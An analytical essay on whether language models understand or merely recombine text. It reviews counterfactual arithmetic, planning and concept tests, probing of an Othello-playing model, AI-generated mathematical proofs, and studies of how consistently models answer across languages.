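Arithmetic in an unusual base uses the same method as ordinary arithmetic but changes one rule. Base 9 has no digit 9, so counting goes 7, 8, 10, 11. The sum 36 + 47 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 6 and 7 make thirteen, which is one nine with four left over. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, but a system that has only learned the patterns of base-10 sums will answer 83.

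*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes such a test, in which GPT-4 and other leading models of the time did two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11, so comparing scores across the bases shows how much exposure matters. To check that the models had understood the instruction, the researchers asked them which number follows another in the new base. According to the summary in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025), scores on this and other altered tasks fell clearly but stayed above chance.

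A drop in accuracy from base 10 to base 9 is weak evidence against understanding on its own, since people also make more mistakes in base 9. Pure recall of base-10 sums can't explain above-chance scores in base 9. The results fit a model that has learned part of a general method and applies it more reliably to the kinds of problems that were more common in its training data.

A similar dispute arose over letter puzzles. For example, if abcd changes to abce, then ijkl should change to ijkm. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on these puzzles when given a shuffled alphabet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) replies that finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet requires counting along a list, which language models were known to be bad at. It adds that models often write and run code when they need an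 exact position in a list. On this view, the models recognized the analogy but miscounted. The reply is convincing because a test of analogy should not depend on counting, as the original task did.

The most dramatic failure was on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking coloured blocks. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues report that people found a working plan for 78 percent of the problems and GPT-4, at its best, for 35.6 percent. The researchers also made a "Mystery" version, which replaces terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words or codes but keeps the same logic. GPT-4's score fell to zero, or 2 percent if it first saw one worked example. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had been relying on familiar descriptions of blocks, but not that all language models do. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers,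 and it solved about half of the Mystery problems and nearly all of the ordinary ones. The wording still greatly affected o1-preview's performance, but the model did not depend on it entirely.

Reasoning models also show such drops. *ABench-Physics* (2025) compares models' accuracy on fixed physics problems and on a changing version. All fifteen models scored between 19 and 28 percentage points lower on the changing version. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on the fixed problems, 79 percent, but also the largest drop, to 51 percent. Some of its lead may therefore have come from familiarity with the questions, although calculation errors could also have lowered its score.

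### Defining a concept and misapplying it

GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They named the phenomenon after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with nothing behind them.

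Mancoridis and colleagues begin with why exams work for people. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant example or definition as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that nobody with a mistaken interpretation would answer entirely correctly. But this works only for the mistakes people make. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in some way that no person does, it may pass the exam with the wrong interpretation, and Block's table is the extreme case of this.

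To find out whether this happens, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, the model had to use the concept, and it failed 40 percent of the time both at producing an example and at editing one. For judging whether something was an example, the reported failure rate is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models got about 27 percent of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

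These failure rates are high for a system that can recite the definition, but the study had no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. That is plausible for rhymes but less so for the questions on psychological bias, where models had to spot biases in posts from a Reddit forum and match the verdict of behavioural scientists. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to notice it in a story. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes the related complaint that it is odd to test reasoning models on problems most people couldn't reason through without mistakes.

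A second experiment needs no human judges. A model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then classifies that text in a separate conversation. A model with a wrong but stable idea of a slant rhyme would label its own text consistently, so inconsistency suggests that it has no single idea of the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. The last two were trained to reason at length before answering, so this incoherence isn't inherent in language models. R1 still failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, which suggests that a model can be consistent about a concept and still apply it wrongly.

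The newest of these models came out in early 2025, and developers have since replaced all of them, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. But for them too, a high score on a test written for people doesn't show that a model has the concept as people have it. The failures also don't show that the model was only recombining word forms, because it might have a partial concept, or one that it uses only in some tasks. Deciding between these possibilities requires examining what happens inside the model.

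### Inside a model that plays Othello

The clearest internal test uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists the squares played, such as "D3, C5, F6", but not the colours of the discs, which may have changed several times. To know which moves are legal, one has to work out the current board from the whole list.

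Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million such lists, made up of random legal moves. The model started with random weights and learned only to predict the next move. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board, and the squares were represented as 60 different tokens. After training, its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 moves. The researchers then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version still almost never predicted an illegal move in games with the missing opening, so it hadn't simply memorised openings.

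Those results describe the model's behaviour, which a good enough set of shortcuts could perhaps produce. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate small program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state partway through a game whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on a model with random weights, so most of the information came from what the model had learned.

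A probe can still mislead, because it might do part of the computation itself and because information can be present in a model without affecting its output. So the researchers picked one square, adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe read that disc as the other colour, and let the model finish its calculation. If those numbers represented the board, the model should now predict moves that would be legal on the altered board, even though it had been given the same list of moves.

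After the edit to its internal state, the model's predictions closely matched the legal moves on the altered board. They differed from those moves by about 2.7 squares on average before the edit and about 0.1 afterwards. This also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, so the model could not have copied the answer from a game in its training data. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler description of the same states. The model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and adding a single vector is enough to flip a disc.

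This result meets the working definition of conceptual understanding on a very small scale. The model has states that stand for squares and discs, and it uses them to answer in new situations. The result also shows that training a model to predict the next token can produce such states, so "it only predicts tokens" isn't an argument against their existence. It doesn't show that a chatbot has similar states for coconuts or the French Revolution. Critics concerned with grounding can add that nothing in the model's training connected it to an actual board.

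Later work shows that these internal models can be less complete than they look. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave trained models small new tasks and examined how they generalised. Othello models tended to treat two different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. They had learned enough about the board to predict moves, which was all their training rewarded. Another model predicted planets' paths very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a strange law that differed from Newton's and varied with the sample. A model can therefore have internal states that track something real and still lack the general principle that a physicist would infer from the same data.

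### Extrapolation as a middle position

Results like these have led some researchers to reject both the parrot description and claims of human-like reasoning. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues propose "context-directed extrapolation", in which a model extends patterns from its training data and the prompt determines which ones. In their example, a model given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" answers 12, inferring from the first two sums that it should add an extra 1. They say this refutes the stochastic parrot view, because the most likely token after "8 + 3 =" is 11.

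It refutes only the crude version of the critique, in which a model predicts from just the last few words. A language model calculates probabilities from the whole prompt, and after those two examples 12 may well be the most likely token. To give 12 a high probability, the model has to detect a rule and apply it to new numbers, which is more than stitching together remembered text, even if a critic can say that it is still choosing likely forms.

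On the other side, the paper uses a well-known scale of educational goals to argue that models reach "understand" but not "apply". A student who "understands" verbs can explain what a verb is and recognise one, while a linguist "applies" that knowledge to work out the parts of speech of an unknown language. The evidence includes the Blocksworld results, the altered arithmetic and a test in which children aged 9 to 11 identified social blunders about twice as often as the best model. This was a reasonable summary of studies that mostly tested models from before 2025. But the position is hard to test because "extrapolation" has no stated limit. Almost any success could count as extrapolation from something, unless the position's defenders say in advance which problems extrapolation can't solve.

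### New mathematics as evidence

Unsolved problems are an obvious test, since their solutions can't be in the training data. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from its models. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one settles the other. It says that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that stays fast as the problems grow. The conjecture implies that, for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard.

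In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a value as a long, redundant string, so that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few places in it. Earlier work had relied on the "long code" and the "short code", and Moshkovitz said this was neither.

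The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. One would expect a system that only copied the style of mathematics papers to produce text that sounds like a proof but fails this check. The check also rules out luck, because a blind guesser with an even chance of getting each step right would complete a 1,000-step proof about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Lean can check a proof without understanding it, but checking is mechanical, and nobody has a mechanical procedure for finding proofs like this one in a reasonable time.

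But Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It names earlier results without explaining why they apply, and its citations are often irrelevant. Citing papers because mathematics articles usually cite papers is a good example of what critics mean by parroting. Yet the same paper contains a new construction and a correct argument. A model can evidently imitate the form of scholarship in one paragraph and do original mathematics in the next, so the question of whether it is a parrot may not have a single answer even within one text.

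The proof is hard for the middle position to explain. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues don't count success at tasks a model was specifically trained for, such as chess, and developers do train models on mathematics. But training on problems with known answers doesn't give a model a code that nobody knew. Inventing one and using it to settle an open question looks very much like their description of "apply", which is using earlier learning to solve a new problem.

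Every written proof recombines existing words and symbols, and most human mathematics recombines existing ideas, so a critic could still say that the new code must be a recombination without distinguishing it from human work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. They too built on their predecessors, and nobody would take that as a sign that they lacked understanding. Calling the proof a recombination counts against the model's understanding only if it includes the claim that no internal state represents what the symbols are about. The proof is strong but indirect evidence against that claim, because it is hard to see how a system could define a new object and reason correctly about it through a long argument without some state that kept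 track of the object. A more direct test would be to edit such a state, as Li and colleagues did with a model's representation of the Othello board.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) criticises sceptics who dismiss each new achievement and then say that nobody doubted it was possible. The criticism is fair when applied to anyone who predicted that language models would fail at unfamiliar problems. Searle made no such prediction, and a proof written in the Chinese room would challenge his argument no more than a conversation would. Success in mathematics is also little evidence of grounding, because the meaning of a mathematical term lies largely in its relations to other terms, which a model can learn from text. The term doesn't refer to a physical object, as "coconut" does.

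In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and has been checked by computer. In the ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas in a form they can explain to one another. Until they do, nobody will fully understand the proof.

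## Would a system that understands give the same answer in every language?

Translating a question changes all its words but should not change the correct answer, so it looks like a good way to test whether a model understands the question or only recombines patterns. You would expect a colleague fluent in French and English to give the same answer in both languages when asked whether a statement is true. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, turned that expectation into a test for language models. Their paper is the best-developed case for treating differences in a model's answers between languages as evidence about understanding.

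### One planet with two names

The argument starts from a distinction that the German logician Gottlob Frege drew in 1892. "The morning star" and "the evening star" are both names for the planet Venus. It is trivial that the morning star is the morning star, but people had to discover that the morning star is the evening star. If a name's meaning were only the thing it stands for, the two statements would be equally informative. Frege concluded that a name has both a reference, the thing it stands for, and a sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" presents Venus as a light before sunrise, and "the evening star" presents it as a light after sunset.

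In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) combine this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that language gets its meaning from its effect on the world. Different expressions can then be tied to the same thing outside language. Someone who knows that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus should answer questions about them the same way, and someone who knows where Airbus has its headquarters should name the same city in English and German.

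Frege's example also shows that different answers count against a speaker only if the speaker knows the questions are equivalent. A person can understand both names and still say different things about them, because they haven't learned that both names refer to the same planet. Ohmer and colleagues therefore have the model translate the questions itself. This check is sensible but imperfect, because a model that can translate a question on request may not connect the two versions when it is later given only the German one.

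### Asking, translating and asking again

The procedure has four steps.

1. Give the model n questions and record its answers, r₁ to rₙ.
2. Ask the model to translate each question into another language, or to reword it.
3. Put the new versions to the model in separate conversations and record those answers, r₁* to rₙ*.
4. Compare each pair of answers and compute the consistency, C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*), where f is 1 if the two answers mean the same and 0 if they don't.

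A score of 1 means the model always gave matching answers, whether or not they were right. A model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German is consistent but wrong, because the capital is Rabat.

The 2023 study tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on two tasks in English, German and Chinese. In the paraphrase task, the model judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. In the inference task, it judged whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither.

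| Task and direction of translation | Consistency, all questions | Where the original answer was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, English to German | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Paraphrase, English to Chinese | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase, German to English | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase, Chinese to English | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase, same English twice | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
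| Inference, English to German | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Inference, English to Chinese | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Inference, German to English | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Inference, Chinese to English | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Inference, same English twice | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

GPT-3.5 changed between 14 and 37 percent of its answers when the language changed, but only 1 or 2 percent when given the same English questions again, so random variation alone doesn't explain the differences between languages.

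Bad translation could also explain why the answers changed. Ohmer and colleagues compared the model's translations with reference translations and found them good, except from Chinese to English. Translation quality was also almost unrelated to whether the answer changed, with correlations of 0.09 at most. The Chinese-to-English scores are less reliable because the model garbled its own instructions when translating in this direction. Native speakers noticed that the instructions referred to whether "the following sentence" had the same meaning when there were two sentences.

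GPT-3.5 could do the tasks, at least in English, where it got 77 percent of the paraphrase questions and 71 percent of the inference questions right, compared with the 50 and 33 percent expected from guessing. It got only 48 percent of the German inference questions right, but this rose to 65 percent when it first translated the whole task into English. It had the skill and could translate, but it didn't apply the skill to the German version. Much of the trouble came from the German instructions. Even when the sentences stayed in the original language and only the instructions changed, consistency ranged from 0.69 to 0.93.

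### Shared mistakes

A model might give the right answer in two languages because it learned that answer twice, from separate English and German texts. It is less likely to have learned the same mistake twice, so Ohmer and colleagues consider matching wrong answers better evidence of knowledge shared between languages than matching right ones. In both studies GPT-3.5 was less consistent across languages when it was wrong, so they infer that it had worked out at least some of its right answers separately in each language.

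The same figures also contain evidence for the other side. GPT-3.5 got 24 percent of the paraphrase questions wrong after translating them from English into German. If its mistakes in the two languages had been unrelated, it would have repeated about 24 percent of its English mistakes in German, but it repeated 67 percent. Something common to both languages was causing errors, though it need not have been a shared idea of what the sentences meant. The task pairs sentences that use nearly the same words in a different order, such as "The Tabaci River is a tributary of the River Leurda" and the same statement with the rivers swapped. A model that answered "yes" whenever the words overlapped would make the same mistakes in any language.

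The 2024 study added simple factual questions in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, including questions about the birth years of writers and the headquarters of companies. GPT-3.5 did better when the language of the question matched the subject, except on Italian questions about writers. Its accuracy on Dutch writers, for example, was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than on average across the five languages. This is the most direct evidence in either study that access to a fact depended on the language, but the effect is small. If GPT-3.5 had stored facts about Dutch writers only in Dutch, it should have done much worse on the same questions in Swedish, unless its training data also covered those writers in Swedish.

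### Newer models

Both studies used versions of GPT-3.5 from the first half of 2023, so their percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The closest recent comparison is Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad's *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026). In October 2025, they gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and in English. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the languages, but each model chose the same option in both for only 75 to 83 percent of the questions. The models got some questions right only in Persian and others only in English. These differences cancelled out in the totals, so equal scores in two languages can hide a good deal of inconsistency.

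It is unclear how much of this the language caused, because each model answered each version only once. Some answers might have changed on a second run of the same Persian question.

In the same study, GPT-5 got 56 questions wrong in both languages and chose the same wrong option on 46 of them (82 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 53 of 87 (61 percent), and the other two models fell in between. Picking at random among three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. By the standard that Ohmer and colleagues proposed, the higher rates are evidence of something common to the two languages. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because exam writers choose wrong options that match likely mistakes, and a solver who worked separately in each language could make the same mistake twice. *MuBench* (2025), a set of tests in 61 languages, provides similar evidence. On one inference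 task, GPT-4o was less accurate than several open models but at least as consistent across languages.

Opinions show a wider spread. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how eight models voted on Swiss referendum questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the questions and Claude on 93.8 percent, but Llama did so on only 58.3 percent and Mistral on 50.0 percent. Grok was consistent on 83.3 percent, but it voted "yes" on at most 17 percent of the questions in any language. This shows a weakness of the measure, since a model that always voted "no" would be perfectly consistent even if it ignored the questions.

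### Rewording a question in English

GPT-3.5 also changed its answers when questions were reworded in English. Ohmer and colleagues had it reword questions about Olympic downhill medallists. It gave the same answer to both wordings only 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent when it was given the identical question twice. When asked for the women's bronze medallist of 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli for one wording and Karin Dedler for the other.

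A critic can fairly reply that a stochastic parrot would be expected to be sensitive to wording. But that argument doesn't depend on comparing languages, and a tester could make it more easily with English paraphrases. To show that changing the language matters in itself, a study has to find that translation changes more answers than rewording in the same language does. Translation tended to change more answers in the 2024 results, though Ohmer and colleagues qualified this finding with "if anything".

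Another problem with the medallist questions is that GPT-3.5 mostly didn't know the answers. Its accuracy on them was below 38 percent in every version. A person who half remembers several skiers may also name a different one when the question is reworded, and that shows a poor memory for skiing results, not a failure to understand the question. Ohmer and colleagues reply that the model had a clear favourite, since it usually repeated its answer when the wording stayed the same. However, they ran it at a low "temperature", which makes the random draw favour the most likely token even more strongly. At their setting of 0.2, a model that preferred one of two names by 70 percent to 30 would print that name about 99 percent of the time, so it would look certain even if a slight change in the question could switch its answer.

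Perfect consistency across languages is too strict a requirement. Ohmer and colleagues call consistency a necessary criterion for grasping meaning, but people don't fully meet it either. For example, what bilingual people recall can depend on the language of the question. A more reasonable requirement is consistency on subjects and in languages that the system handles well.

### When different answers are both right

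The test also assumes that the translated question has the same correct answer. That is true for questions about capital cities and atomic numbers, but it may not be for questions that use some ordinary words. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue this from survey results in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*. In one story, a person who has never skied studies textbooks and videos about skiing. When asked whether this person knows how to ski, 19 percent of English speakers said yes, compared with 68 percent of Japanese speakers, who were asked using the standard Japanese translation of "knows how to". In another story, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. Here 79 percent of English speakers and 17 percent of Japanese speakers said that the person knows how to sing.

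Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the two phrases express different concepts, although each is the correct translation of the other. If so, a bilingual speaker who follows the usage of each language should say "no" to the skiing question in English and "yes" in Japanese.

They asked four chatbots about these stories in 2024. ChatGPT-4o answered "no" to both in both languages. Copilot, which Microsoft had built on the same model, gave the same answer as most speakers of each language, so its answers changed with the language. ChatGPT would get full marks on a consistency test and Copilot none, even though ChatGPT disagreed with most Japanese speakers about skiing and most English speakers about singing.

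That doesn't mean Copilot understood the difference between the two concepts. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, it replied that it had been inconsistent, whereas a speaker who knew both languages well might have explained that the words differ. ChatGPT and Claude did no better when the researchers showed them conflicting answers they had given within a single language. They revised their answers, but not in the same direction every time. This seems more serious than the original inconsistency, because the models had both answers available and still didn't settle on one.

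A similar difficulty arises in medicine, even when the concepts are the same in every language. The language of a question can suggest where a patient lives, and good advice may depend on that. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes tests that treat Spanish physicians' answers as correct in every language, though the test makers consulted no physicians from other countries.

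These cases limit which questions a tester can use, but they don't refute the inference, which applied only to questions with the same meaning. They also show that a tester can't rely on the model's translations alone, because Copilot translated the skiing and singing stories itself and nothing in its translations would have alerted a tester to the problem.

### What a pass would show

A model that gives the same answer in every language may still have learned each answer separately. Ohmer and colleagues accept this and say their method provides mainly negative evidence. *ECLeKTic* (2025) raises the same problem for well-known facts, since a model may have memorised the capital of France in dozens of languages. It therefore uses facts that are little known in most languages, which a model is less likely to have learned separately in each one.

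High accuracy also guarantees high consistency. If a model answers 95 percent of the questions correctly in each of two languages, it must answer at least 90 percent correctly in both, so its consistency is at least 90 percent. Unless a comparison accounts for this, any improvement in knowledge looks like an improvement in consistency. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore compares consistency separately for questions that a model gets right in both languages, in one or in neither.

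Developers can also train for consistency directly. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, had models translate 1,000 English mathematics problems and answer each one many times in every language. Training rewarded an answer according to how often the model had given it across all the languages, without using the correct answers. The largest model's average accuracy on a school mathematics test still rose from 55.2 to 76.9 percent. The models evidently had more mathematical ability than they had been using in their weaker languages, so the training did more than make their answers consistent. But once developers reward consistency, a high consistency score is much weaker evidence of anything else, including understanding.

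A model can also give the same answer in two languages for different reasons. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared the reasoning that six models wrote out in seven languages, using only cases where both answers were correct. The steps often differed in content and order. As a control, they reworded some questions in English for two of the models. On 272 of 337 questions, the two English explanations resembled each other more than English explanations resembled those in other languages. GPT-3.5's answers had shown a similar pattern, though less clearly, so changing the language probably has an effect beyond that of rewording. But the comparison of explanations covers only what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their answers, and two people who both understand a problem can also solve it in different ways.

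### Two languages with no dictionary

A stricter test would ensure that the model had never seen the two languages side by side. *Testing “True” Language Understanding in LLMs*, a forum post by an engineering student, proposes inventing two languages, A and B, that describe the same small set of concepts. "Red circle" might be "zix-kol" in A and "nare-tup" in B. A model would train on texts in both languages but never see a translation. The post argues that if the model could then translate "zix-kol" as "nare-tup", it must have gone from A's words to the concepts and from the concepts to B's words.

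The model may be unable to learn from texts alone which concept a word stands for. Suppose two languages each have four colour words and three shape words, and the texts in each language combine them all equally often. A model could work out which words belong to the group of four and which to the group of three. But there are 24 ways to match the colour words of one language with those of the other, and 6 ways to match the shape words, so 144 dictionaries would fit the texts equally well. Even an intelligent learner could choose the right one only by luck, so a model's failure to choose it wouldn't be evidence about whether the model understands.

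Richer languages would make the task possible. If both sets of texts mentioned that blood is red and grass is green, the word for red would have a distinctive pattern of use in each. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, which considers whether sperm whale calls could be translated, concludes that accuracy depends on how complex the source language is and how much common ground the two languages have. The very small languages that the post recommends starting with are therefore the least suitable.

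Success with richer languages would show that the model had learned how the words in each language relate to one another and could match the two patterns. That would be strong evidence against the idea that it had merely memorised pairs of phrases. Anyone who thinks a concept is mostly its role among other concepts could count it as evidence of understanding. Success wouldn't establish grounding, because a model could line up two networks of words without connecting either one to the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller had already allowed that accurate translation might not require understanding.

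A comment on the post suggests that Google had already done the experiment. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model that learned to translate from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish, and could then translate from Portuguese to Spanish. But it had learned from translated sentences for both pairs, with English as a bridge, which the proposal forbids. A more relevant finding, which Fu, Liu and colleagues set out to explain, is that language models can still translate after researchers remove from the training text sentences that appear alongside their translations. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) also reports that adding translated sentences to the training text made little difference to how well a model's internal states for different languages lined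 up. Real languages still share names, numerals and much of their subject matter, so they don't meet the proposal's requirement for an unconnected pair.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) comes closer. It reports on small models trained on invented languages that can express the same facts. Between 0 and 30 percent of the facts appeared in both languages in the training data, and the names of people and cities were the same in both, which gave the models some links between them. Some models learned to state every fact in a language in which they had never seen it. Others did not, although performance within each language did not distinguish the two groups. One model that had mastered both years and cities in the original language transferred the years perfectly but not the cities.

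## How large are the gaps between languages, and what causes them?

In mid-2026, leading language models were roughly 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on little-known facts when asked in a language other than the one most used to write about those facts. The same models lost almost no accuracy between languages on school mathematics. Several slightly older models did better in Spanish or Italian than in English on a test of plain reading. These tests measure different things, and the gaps have different causes.

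Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation founded in 1992, has an article only in the Hindi Wikipedia. Suppose a model gives the right founding year when asked in Hindi but a wrong one when asked in Hebrew. It may process Hebrew too poorly to interpret the question. It may interpret the question correctly but be unable to use a fact it learned in Hindi. Or it may give 1992 the highest probability in Hebrew too, but by so little that random sampling often produces another year.

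If a model can't use a fact it learned from Hindi text to answer a question in Hebrew, the fact may never have been shared between the two languages, so that nothing the model learned from the Hindi text affects its Hebrew answers. Alternatively, the fact may be available in Hebrew, but the model fails to retrieve it for this question. In that case, a hint or more reasoning should bring out the right answer.

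*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, sorts errors by comparing a model's answers in the local language with its answers in English. If the model misses a question in both, it may never have learned the fact. If it succeeds only in the local language, it can probably retrieve the fact more easily in that language, though a poor English translation could also explain the result. If it succeeds only in English, it may process the local language poorly or have trouble retrieving the fact in it. This comparison narrows down the cause but seldom settles it, and experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative.

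### Two tests of local knowledge

*ECLeKTic* has 384 questions, each in twelve languages, drawn from articles that existed in only one of those languages' Wikipedias in July 2023. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, had an article only in German. In early 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, answered correctly in both the article's language and the other language being tested in 41.6 percent of cases. When it answered correctly in the article's language, it also did so in the other language 65.0 percent of the time.

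That 65 percent reflects both failed transfer and unstable answers. A model with an even chance of answering any question correctly in any language would get only about half of the questions it answered correctly in German right again in French, even though language made no difference to it. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* by asking each question ten times in every language and comparing the success rates. They tested twenty models on ECLeKTic, school mathematics and academic multiple-choice questions. The table gives some of their results. Each gap is the accuracy in the original language minus the average accuracy in the others, with English as the original language for mathematics and multiple choice.

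| Model | Facts: accuracy in other languages (%) | Facts: gap (points) | Mathematics: gap (points) | Multiple choice: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 8.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 10.3 | −1.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 8.7 | −2.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5 | 6.4 | 1.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 29.4 | 13.3 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
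| Gemma-3-1B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 24.7 | 2.7 |

A model can have a small gap because it does poorly in every language. Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, answered almost no factual questions correctly in any language, so its gap on facts was only 0.8 points. Bajpai and colleagues therefore also compare success rates question by question and fit a straight line through zero. A slope of 1 would mean that a model does as well in other languages as in the original. On facts, Gemini 3 Flash had a slope of 0.85 and Gemma-3-1B about 0.48. Among models whose training data run to January 2025 or later, the median slope was 0.98 for mathematics but only 0.75 for facts.

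Sharing a script also mattered for facts. The average slope was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different ones. In mathematics the figures were almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.89. A likely reason is that a model can work out a sum from the question, but to recall a date from its weights it needs a cue in the question.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) reports much larger gaps, partly because it compares a model's best language with its worst. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions about topics of local interest. The three top-scoring models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, averaged about 34 percent, and the gaps between their best and worst languages were 35, 39 and 49 points. However, each language had its own questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in question difficulty. Tagalog had the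 second-highest average score, which Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute to easier questions.

A fairer comparison uses the same question in two languages. When human translators put the local questions into English, the three top models scored 3 to 6 points lower than they had in the local language. Since these models are usually stronger in English, the local language seems to have made the facts easier to retrieve. Even the best models were right in both languages on only 46 percent of the questions they got right in at least one.

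Scoring rules can create a gap too. MultiLoKo requires an exact match, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to do 24 points better in local languages than in English because its English answers did not follow the required format. *PolyFact* (2026) describes another case, in which a model is asked a question in a language that uses the Latin script, answers correctly in English, and is marked wrong.

### Command of the language

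A reading test can measure a model's command of a language without depending on stored facts. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), Moskvina, Montero and colleagues gave three models 40 short puzzles in twelve languages. In one, the model reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and must answer whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the puzzles into their native languages, and 40 people per language answered them for comparison. The table shows estimated accuracy in seven of the languages.

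| Language | People (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Grok-3 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

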